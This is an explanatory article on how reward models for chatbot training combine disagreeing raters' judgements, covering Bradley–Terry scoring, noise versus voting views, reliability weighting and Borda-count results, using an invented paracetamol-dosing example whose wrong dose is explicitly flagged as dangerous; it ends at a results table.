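# What reward models learn when raters judge different features of the same response

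## How many raters' judgements become one score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find the response. Developers train reward models on human judgements and then use the scores to train chatbots, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Different raters may judge different features of a response, such as its accuracy, tone, safety or layout. Developers usually merge these judgements into a single score, and it is not obvious what that score measures.

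In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) a healthy adult may take in a day. One answer is short and plain: one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. The other is longer and more polished, with headings, a confident tone and closing warnings about alcohol and liver disease, but it puts the daily limit at twelve tablets, which is wrong and dangerous. A doctor, a layperson and a safety reviewer compare the two. The doctor notices the wrong dose and picks the plain answer. The layperson picks the polished one because it reads as though an expert wrote it. The safety reviewer, who has no medical training, also picks it because it includes warnings, so the answer with the dangerous dose wins by two votes to one.

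The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

### From labels to a score

Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one the rater preferred. Some projects collect ratings instead. In PRISM, a public dataset that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, participants scored up to four responses to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. Researchers can convert ratings into preference pairs by treating the higher-rated of two responses as the preferred one.

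When several raters label the same pair, the developer has to decide how to use their labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe current practice as training on the majority label and filtering out or down-weighting items with high disagreement. For the paracetamol question, the majority label is "polished", which doesn't record the doctor's vote. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) study language models that act as judges. In *Judging with Confidence*, they object that majority labels necessarily erase minority views. They would have the judge predict the share of raters who prefer each response, here two thirds to one third.

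Neither the majority label nor the share records who voted which way. Training one reward model on all raters' judgements without that information is called pooling. The rater's identity then becomes hidden context, meaning that it affected the judgement but is not an input to the reward model.

The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

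P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the polished answer scores 1.2 and the plain one 0.5. The difference is 0.7 and exp(−0.7) is about 0.50, so the formula gives 1/1.50, or a 67% chance that a rater prefers the polished answer. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.5 would also give 67%.

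Training uses the formula to infer scores from the raters' choices. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score, and training adjusts it to minimise the average of −log P(preferred response over rejected response) across all pairs. With the three paracetamol labels taken separately, this loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share of two thirds, which means a score difference of about 0.69. With the majority label alone, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so only the rest of the data and the limits on training keep the difference from growing further.

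The reward model also has to score responses that no rater has seen, so it learns from whatever features the preferred responses share across many pairs. A feature is any property of a response that can sway a rating, such as length, tone or a factual error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, says that the score represents whatever aspects of the response the rater is using on the sampled data. If the rejected responses are all obviously bad, the data may teach the model format preferences and coarse refusal but not subtle truthfulness.

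The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. Reward models differ in design. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset of human comparisons and two kinds of reward model trained on it, conventional Bradley–Terry models and newer generative models that write a critique of a response before scoring it.

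The same formula ranks whole models. On Arena, a public website where users compare the responses of two unnamed models, a Bradley–Terry calculation turns the votes into one rating for each model. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count. LMArena's released ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes an extension for "style-controlled" leaderboards, so the people who run the ranking evidently think that style can affect votes.

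### Four causes behind one label

Bradley–Terry probabilities can arise even when no rater makes mistakes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives them for raters who never waver. Each rater compares the two responses through a personal bias, and the formula holds as long as the biases follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. The same 67% can therefore describe identical raters who each make mistakes a third of the time or consistent raters who differ from one another.

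To separate these cases it helps to write down what a single rater does. Psychologists have long modelled a judgement as a weighted sum:

judgement = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + … + error

A weight is how much a feature affects a particular rater's judgement. A weighted sum of the features predicts people's judgements well, though they surely don't calculate it in their heads. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarises research on human judgement which found that non-linear terms typically add little, and that even people with considerable experience of a task differ substantially in their weights.

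Two features, correct dose and polish, are enough to compare the paracetamol answers. The plain answer has 1 for dose and 0 for polish, and the polished answer has 0 for dose and 1 for polish. In this example, the doctor's weights are 3 for dose and 1 for polish, so the doctor scores the plain answer 3 and the polished answer 1. The layperson's vote for the polished answer has four possible explanations.

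| Cause | Weight on dose | Weight on polish | Dose as the layperson sees it | Plain answer | Polished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 3 | 1 | plain correct, polished wrong | 3 | 1, plus a slip |
| Different weights | 1 | 3 | plain correct, polished wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Not noticing the feature | 3 | 1 | not considered | 0 | 1 |
| Perceiving the feature differently | 3 | 1 | plain wrong, polished correct | 0 | 4 |

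Random error covers slips, fatigue and inattention. If the errors follow the Bradley–Terry curve, a rater with the doctor's weights would still pick the polished answer about 12% of the time. A rater with different weights has seen the mistake but cares more about something else, perhaps because they already know the limit and want a clear leaflet to pass on. A rater who doesn't notice the dose may care about accuracy as much as the doctor does. A rater who perceives the dose differently has read both numbers and believes the confidently stated "twelve" is correct.

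Each cause needs a different remedy. Adding raters would reduce the effect of random error, but it wouldn't help with a dosing error that most people miss. If the cause is that raters weight features differently, there may be no mistake to correct, and someone would have to decide whose weights should count.

All four rows of the table end in the same label. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves more generally that anonymous forced choices can't show why raters disagree. If raters split 50–50 on a pair, each might have real preferences that waver between the two responses, half might firmly prefer one response and half the other, or none might have a preference and all chose only because the interface made them. These three cases produce identical data, so no method of analysis can tell them apart, however much data it has. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous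 Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany, Alomar and colleagues, 2025) reaches the related conclusion that, without information about who gave which label, no estimator in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can consistently recover how much raters differ in the strength of their preferences.

Better data can partly distinguish firm disagreement from random answers. Saravanan and colleagues show that if raters label the same pair twice, the lasting part of their disagreement equals the rate at which two different raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with themselves. If raters are evenly and firmly divided, two random raters disagree half the time and no rater disagrees with themselves, so the difference is a half. If every rater flips a coin, both rates are a half and the difference is zero. Letting raters abstain then identifies those who have no preference.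 The proof assumes that raters judge the pair afresh the second time, so those who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are. The paper's experiments use only synthetic data.

Repeated labels separate random error from lasting differences between raters, but they don't show why those differences exist. A layperson who never checks doses, one who always trusts the confident number and one who cares mostly about polish will each repeat their vote. A doctor who skims and misses the dose once would instead show up as random error. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar problem with the wording of instructions, where one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, so all three can be consistent while answering different questions.

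### The lens model and policy capturing

Psychologists studied this problem decades before chatbots existed. Egon Brunswik's lens model describes how people judge things they can't observe, as they often have to. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist guessing the height of a skyscraper. The tourist can't observe the height directly but can count floors and compare nearby buildings. These visible cues are the "lens". A cue's ecological validity is how closely it is actually related to the height, and its cue utilisation is how much weight the tourist gives it. The tourist judges well when the weights given to the cues match their validities.

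Like the tourist, the layperson in the paracetamol case cannot tell directly whether the dose is right, so they infer it from the confident tone and tidy layout. The doctor remembers the correct limit, which is a much better cue.

If the parts of the judgement and of the truth that the cues leave unexplained are unrelated, accuracy (the correlation between judgement and truth) is a product of three terms:

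accuracy = match between the two sets of weights × predictability of the truth from the cues × consistency of the judge

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these quantities from 259 task environments. Mean accuracy was 0.55, mean match 0.81 and mean consistency 0.80. A statistical model of each judge, which applies that judge's own weights consistently, would have reached a mean accuracy of 0.64. A model fitted to inconsistent raters' judgements can therefore be more accurate than the raters themselves, but it removes only the inconsistency and keeps the wrong weights. Match was also worse with more than three cues (0.71, against 0.88 with two or three), and a chatbot's answer has far more than three.

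Kenneth Hammond extended the lens model to two judges who look at the same cues. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) describes a version in which agreement between the judges is approximately the similarity of their weights times the consistency of each. Two raters with identical weights and a consistency of 0.8 would therefore correlate at only 0.64. Researchers call this false disagreement, because the raters' judgements differ even though they weight the cues the same way. False agreement occurs when people with different weights reach the same answer. The layperson chose the polished answer for its tone and the safety reviewer chose it for its warnings, but their two labels look like a consensus.

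Policy capturing estimates how much weight a judge gives each feature of a case. The researcher has one person judge many cases, measures the features of each case, and regresses the judgements on the features. The coefficients are the estimated weights. Yang and Thompson (2016) used a similar method in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, but computed the weights from simple correlations. They gave 63 student nurses and 34 experienced nurses 25 written cases based on real patients, each with five vital signs, and asked which patients were at risk of acute deterioration. The nurses gave temperature too much weight, with a median relative weight of 0.149 compared with 0.052 based on the patients' actual outcomes. They gave level of consciousness too little, 0.245 compared with 0.301.

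Chen and colleagues applied the approach to chatbots, using 29,347 PRISM ratings from 1,396 people. They compared responses to the same prompt and held other measured features constant. Responses that were one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, while cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05 points).

These regression weights cover only the features that someone thought to measure, so a weight on length may actually reflect thoroughness. Fixed weights also can't describe a rater who attends to different cues on different occasions. The worst limitation in the paracetamol case is that a coefficient doesn't distinguish between three of the four causes. A layperson whose ratings show no weight on correct doses may not care about doses, may not read them, or may be unable to tell a right one from a wrong one. Distinguishing these causes requires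 other evidence, such as where raters look, what reasons they give, and what changes when the rater is an expert.

### Four views of the merged score

People who build and study reward models hold roughly four views on pooling raters' labels. The first is that raters share a standard and each label is that standard plus error, so pooling enough labels will recover the standard. The second is that raters want different things and pooling is a vote among them, under a rule that nobody deliberately chose and that is close to the Borda count, which ranks options by their average share of wins. The third is that pooling rewards what every rater can see, because polish affects nearly all the labels, while an error such as a wrong dose affects only the labels of the few raters who catch it. The fourth is that raters or models should score each attribute, such as correctness or safety, separately,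 and developers should combine the scores using explicit weights.

The views differ on questions of fact. The noise view requires that raters make different errors and that these errors don't all favour the polished answer. The voting view requires that raters weight features differently, and that these differences persist when a rater judges again and when everyone has noticed the same things. If the layperson would switch to the plain answer after seeing the correct limit, the disagreement wasn't about values, which supports the third view. Scoring features separately helps only if a rater can judge the dose without being influenced by the polish.

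## The view that pooling cancels noise around a shared standard

If raters share a standard and differ only in their mistakes, pooling their judgments is a good way to recover it. Suppose each rater picks the better of two responses 70% of the time and errs independently of the others. The majority of three raters is then right 78% of the time, and the majority of eleven 92%. Many preference datasets have too few labels per pair for this, but mistakes can also cancel across pairs. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons between correct and incorrect answers can learn that correct answers usually win, even if raters get a third of the comparisons wrong. These mistakes pull vote shares towards 50%, which makes the score differences too small, but they don't change which response scores higher.

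Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, measured how quickly averaging helps. They used a dataset in which 13 people had rated the similarity of 353 pairs of words on a scale from 1 to 10. Reliability here means how closely the results would match those of another, comparable set of raters, with 1 as a perfect match. It was 0.59 for a single rater and 0.95 for the mean of all 13. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the gain from the reliability r of one rater:

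reliability of the mean of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.59, three raters would reach 0.81. Wong and Paritosh also collected new ratings nearly twenty years after the originals and got almost the same results, 0.57 for one rater and 0.94 for thirteen.

Pooled judgements of chatbot responses can be just as reproducible. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two responses they preferred when the only difference was where an advertisement appeared. Estimates of each position's popularity from random halves of the conversations agreed with a reliability of 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. This is an easy case because there were only four positions to rank and about 1,500 comparisons per condition.

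Summarisation is closer to ordinary chatbot use. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites figures from an early RLHF project in which raters comparing two summaries agreed 72% of the time. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement to 77%. When the project's researchers discussed comparisons among themselves, their agreement rose to about 95%. People who wanted different things from a summary would probably not have reached that level of agreement through discussion, although some may have deferred to a colleague.

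High reliability doesn't show that the average is correct, because a second panel would repeat any mistake that most raters make. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, then k raters are worth only k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, thirteen raters are worth 3.8 independent raters, and no number of raters is worth more than five. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which the judges are language models. Ten judges vote eight to two for a response, but three of the eight share a blind spot, so the vote is weaker evidence than it looks.

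Gooding and Mansoor also tested whether to treat disagreement as noise to avoid. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, choosing the comparisons by how much raters agreed. The model trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate, as the noise view predicts. But the most accurate model was the one trained on pairs from the full range of agreement, ahead of the one trained on the highest-agreement pairs. Near-unanimous pairs often set a bad summary against a decent one, so a model learns less from them about close calls.

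The choice of pairs also changed what the score measured. The high-agreement model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with expert ratings of factual consistency and 0.35 with ratings of coherence. For the model trained on the full range, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.54. Random error alone is unlikely to explain why one correlation was higher and the other lower.

### Why rough weights often work

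The noise view can hold even when raters weight features differently, because scores with quite different weights often rank things similarly. The classic evidence comes from a psychology paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), which compared people's predictions with weighted sums of the same cues. An "improper" model is a weighted sum whose weights nobody has optimised. The weights can be equal or even random, as long as each cue counts in the right direction. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes in four of the studies Dawes summarised.

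| Prediction | Judges | Model of each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

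As in Karelaia and Hogarth's later review, a consistent model of each judge is more accurate than the judge in every case. Models with random weights are about as accurate as the models of the judges, or more so. Most of the improvement therefore comes from applying sensible weights consistently, and the judges' particular weights add little.

Dawes gives a mathematical reason why equal weights predict better than random weights do on average. If several scores are each positively correlated with an outcome, their average is more strongly correlated with it than a typical single score is. The same reasoning applies to raters. If the doctor, the layperson and the safety reviewer each reward good answers more often than not, the average of their scores should be a better guide to quality than a typical rater's score.

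This depends on the features not conflicting with each other. When two features X and Y are unrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. The doctor's weights of 3 for a correct dose and 1 for polish, and the layperson's 1 and 3, would give a correlation of 0.6. If polished answers tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.6 between the two features, the doctor's and the layperson's scores would be uncorrelated. The paracetamol pair has this kind of conflict, because the accurate answer is the plain one. Averages are also unreliable if many raters misread a cue in the same direction, for example by treating a confident tone as a sign of accuracy when it is a sign of inaccuracy.

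Another of Dawes's examples counts against pooling overall preferences. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. Raters have to do this combining themselves when they give a preference label.

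### What pooling learns when weights vary

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states the usual assumption that each label comes from a rater drawn at random from the population. Under this assumption, we can work out what a pooled model learns when raters' weights vary around a mean by finding the probability that a random rater prefers response A to response B.

Let Δ be the list of feature differences, A minus B, and let w be one rater's weights. The rater prefers A if

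w·Δ + ε > 0

where w·Δ is the weighted sum of the differences and ε is random error. Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution across raters, with mean w̄ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each weight varies and how the weights vary together. Suppose also that ε is independent of the weights and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then w·Δ is normal with mean w̄·Δ and variance ΔᵀΣΔ, and adding the error brings the variance to 1 + ΔᵀΣΔ. A normal variable is above zero with probability Φ(mean / standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, so

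P(A preferred) = Φ( w̄·Δ / √(1 + ΔᵀΣΔ) )

The numerator is the preference of a hypothetical rater with average weights and no random error. The denominator grows with disagreement, which moves the probability towards 50% but never past it. So on any given pair, the majority of a large group of raters prefers the response that scores higher under the average weights.

For example, suppose every rater puts a weight of exactly 1 on accuracy. The weight on polish also averages 1, but with a variance of 3, so about 28% of raters have a negative weight and dislike polish. A response with a one-unit advantage in accuracy alone wins with probability Φ(1/√1), or 84%. A response with a one-unit advantage in polish alone wins with probability Φ(1/√4), or 69%. These probabilities correspond to Bradley–Terry score differences of about 1.67 and 0.81. Polish therefore counts about half as much as accuracy,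 although the average rater cares about both equally.

Supporters of pooling can fairly call this sensible behaviour, since the score gives less credit for a quality that some people dislike. But the score can mispredict the majority's choice when features conflict. Suppose one response is a unit better on polish and 0.8 units worse on accuracy. The average rater slightly prefers it, and so do 54% of raters, because Φ(0.2/2) = 0.54. A model that had learned weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for polish, from pairs differing in one feature at a time, would compute 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, predict that only 38% prefer it, and choose the response that most raters reject. If instead all the training pairs differed in polish by about the same amount, the denominator would be constant, and a single score could recover the true one-to-one ratio. So the learned weights depend partly on which pairs the developer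 collected.

The result also assumes that raters' weights follow a bell curve, in which the mean and median are equal. If one rater in ten cares intensely about a feature and the rest mildly dislike it, the mean weight can be positive while most labels go against the feature. Raters who never check a dose also can't be told apart by their labels from raters who don't care about it, so both groups lower the mean weight on accuracy.

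### Raters who disagree with themselves

The noise view is more plausible if people often contradict their own earlier judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this. In the main study, 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them came back three days later and judged some pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the other 24 judgements may have been neutral rather than reversed. A sample of 75 comparisons would give a margin of error of around 11 points either way, but the real margin is probably larger because only ten people took part.

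Two different raters may agree almost as often as one rater agrees with themselves. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues subtract disagreement within one rater from disagreement between raters, which here would give 28.6% − 32%, or slightly below zero. The two studies used different people and tasks, so this result isn't an estimate. But it suggests that raters contradicting themselves this often could account for most ordinary disagreement between raters, which would fit the small gains researchers have had from training on individual raters' data.

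Some evidence goes against this view. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that raters were highly consistent when they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. But different raters agreed only weakly on how similar two responses were in meaning (0.329 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Together, these results suggest lasting differences between people, although similarity ratings may be steadier than preferences. Researchers who sort disagreements in real preference datasets also find causes other than error.

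Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't express a settled preference. In the PRISM data, one participant scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a participant's scores for an identical prompt and response differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real view and answered because the task required an answer. They classed another 14 as preferences made up on the spot. In one of these, a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a person could see as balanced or as evasive, received scores of 87 and 54. Since the researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

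Answers that don't reflect a real preference would still cancel out if their errors were symmetric. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such answers tended to be too low in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, because a careless rating of a prompt that deserves 95 can be far too low but only slightly too high. Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that pooling works when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views and answer through an interface that doesn't distort them. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions.

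Annotators' judgments also depend on how the question is asked. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 annotators judged 720 pairs of responses in two ways, rating each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choosing between the two. Preferences derived from an annotator's ratings matched that annotator's direct choices 60% of the time. Direct choices by two different annotators matched 59% of the time, so changing the format made about as much difference as changing the person. Most of the mismatches between formats involved "no preference" in one of them, and outright reversals were only about 12%.

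Dsouza and Kovatchev also asked whether some pairs are hard to judge in any format. They found that the items with large disagreements in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of 0.25, and concluded that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the item. That conclusion may be too strong, because only two people judged each item, so chance would have strongly affected which items looked ambiguous even if some really were harder. The study also doesn't show how much human raters differ in what they value, because the kinds of annotator it compared were people and language models.

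### Weighting raters by their reliability

If raters share a standard but differ in skill, a developer can improve on counting every vote equally. The standard method goes back to 1979. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* showed how to estimate the error rates of people compiling patient records when nobody knew the true answers. The procedure usually starts by treating the majority vote as correct. It then estimates how often each rater disagrees with those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the raters who disagreed less, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

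In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) developed a version for radiologists who label suspicious regions on scans. If a rater is right with probability p whichever answer is true, the rater's vote has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90% of the time, 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time and zero for one who guesses. A single 90% rater outvotes five 60% raters, whose weights add up to 2.03. The doctor in the paracetamol case seems to need this kind of weighting.

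Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to preference pairs. They estimated each rater's probability of answering "A", "B" or "tie" given each possible true preference, and defined the rater's reliability as the average probability of a correct answer. Mean reliability was 0.646 across the 227 raters of MultiPref, a public preference dataset. They trained language models directly on the inferred preferences, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. Most comparisons showed gains over ordinary pooling. One small model's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but another's fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with the same training method.

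The gains may not come from finding the better raters. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one rater, and the method still helped. The method also classes many more pairs as ties (29% of MultiPref, up from 12%) and drops them from training, which probably contributes to the gains.

The method has a serious flaw when the skilled rater is in the minority. Suppose the doctor and two laypeople judge 100 pairs. The doctor always picks the accurate answer, and the laypeople always pick the polished one. These are the same answer in 70 pairs and different answers in the other 30. The majority vote picks the polished answer every time, so the first round of estimates rates the laypeople as 100% accurate and the doctor as 70% accurate, the reverse of the truth. The next round gives the laypeople's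 votes even more weight.

A better starting point wouldn't necessarily help. The method assumes that, given the true answer, raters make their mistakes independently. Two independent raters who were each wrong 30% of the time would share about nine mistakes in 100 pairs. These two would share 30, which is very unlikely if their mistakes were independent, so the method rates it as more probable that they are right and the doctor is careless. More pairs of the same kind would only raise that probability. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that independence doesn't hold in general.

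Researchers have read low estimates of a rater's ability as a lack of skill. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), two research assistants and two of the authors compared pairs of texts, and a Dawid–Skene model gave the assistants a lower average "ability" (0.697) than the authors (0.740). The paper attributes part of the disagreement to the assistants' lower reliability. That may be right, but two authors who had discussed the concept with each other would also tend to agree, which would raise their ability estimates.

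Repairing the method requires information from outside the votes. Raykar and colleagues let the developer specify in advance that a particular expert deserves more trust. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combines scores from panels of language-model judges and adds hidden factors for influences the judges share, such as a liking for long answers. This reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores. But the calculation finds several shared factors and does not identify which one is quality, and one version of the method picks the strongest by default. That choice would be wrong if the judges agreed more about polish than about accuracy. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human-rated answers.

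## The view that pooling is a vote among raters who want different things

Methods that weight raters by their reliability assume that there is a correct label. If one rater wants a short response and another wants a thorough one, there may be no correct label, and a developer who trains a reward model on their pooled labels is in effect holding a vote. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues that the relevant theory is social choice, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

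Pooling turns out to follow a known voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count. In a Borda election, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival whom that voter ranks lower. For a reward model, the equivalent is a response's average share of wins:

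Borda(A) = average, over all responses B, of P(a random rater prefers A to B)

The hidden context can include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or a lapse of attention, so the theorem doesn't depend on why raters disagree.

### Why training counts votes this way

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of responses. It also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score, regardless of the others' scores. A small penalty on large scores guarantees that a best solution exists and doesn't affect the result.

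Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training reaches its minimum when no small change to any score would reduce the loss. If the score of A rises slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the sum, over A's rivals, of the predicted chance that A wins minus the share of raters who actually prefer A. At the minimum this sum is zero, so for every response A

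Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = Σ P(a random rater prefers A to B)

where both sums run over A's rivals B. Now count each response as drawing with itself, which adds a half to both sides. The right side becomes the Borda count times the number of responses. The left side becomes a function of r(A) that is the same for every response and always rises with r(A). A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

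Training matches each response's average win rate, and may get individual match-ups wrong to achieve this. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking tournament players.

For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A over B over C, and the other 40% rank them B over C over A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each response to each of the others. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these shares, with C's score set to zero.

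| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 0 |

Sixty percent of raters prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C, but B gets the top score because every rater prefers it to C. The scores wrongly imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A. If the developer removes C, which loses to both A and B, from the data, A scores 0.41 higher than B.

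This matters when the groups judge different features. Suppose A is the plain paracetamol answer with the correct limit of eight tablets, B is a polished answer that allows twelve, and C is a slightly less polished one that allows twenty. If 60% of raters judge by the dose and 40% by the polish, they produce the rankings above. The reward model then gives B the highest score, even though most raters checked the dose and ranked A above it.

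The same arithmetic can also make the accurate answer win. Suppose the 60% judge by polish and the 40% by dose. A is the most polished answer but has the worst error, B is correct and fairly tidy, and C is plain with a small error. B still wins, because the Borda count favours responses that few raters place near the bottom, whichever feature they judge by. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and cite the classic complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

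A developer who keeps only the majority label for each pair changes the voting rule, though the step looks like data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, training on majority labels gives the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A now comes first.

### What a Borda count ignores

A Borda count does not measure how strongly a rater feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that each rater contributes only the share of responses that they rank lower, so a rater who finds an answer indispensable counts no more than one who finds it marginally better than the rest. They illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them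 less. This benefits most users slightly but deprives a few of information that they need to pay for college.

One might prefer the response with the highest average utility, meaning the one raters value most on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking agrees with average utility if the variation caused by hidden context is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each. This is roughly what the noise view assumes, so that view holds as a special case. The noise view fails when raters vary more about some responses than about others, as they would if everyone agreed about a plain answer but disagreed about a florid one.

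Comparisons can't always reveal average utility. Suppose everyone values response A at 0. In one population, half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so no method that uses only the comparisons can determine which response is better on average. But a rule that accounted for how strongly raters feel would give extra influence to those with the most extreme views.

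Borda voting also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A had tactically ranked B last, the totals would have been 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would have won. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) consider this less pressing for reward models, because there are so many possible responses and the outcome is a scoring rule rather than a single winner. They think poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are probably more common problems than strategic raters.

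### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B becomes

P(A preferred) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. Another version divides the scale into ten levels and predicts the probability of each. The spread doesn't represent a shortage of data and wouldn't vanish with more of it. It is meant to show how much the score would change if the hidden context changed.

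The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the response pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A pooled model's training data doesn't show which standard applied to which pair. The researchers then gave each model pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers). The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response higher, and how often its scores matched human helpfulness labels on ordinary prompts.

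| Labels used in training | Reward model | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Ten levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
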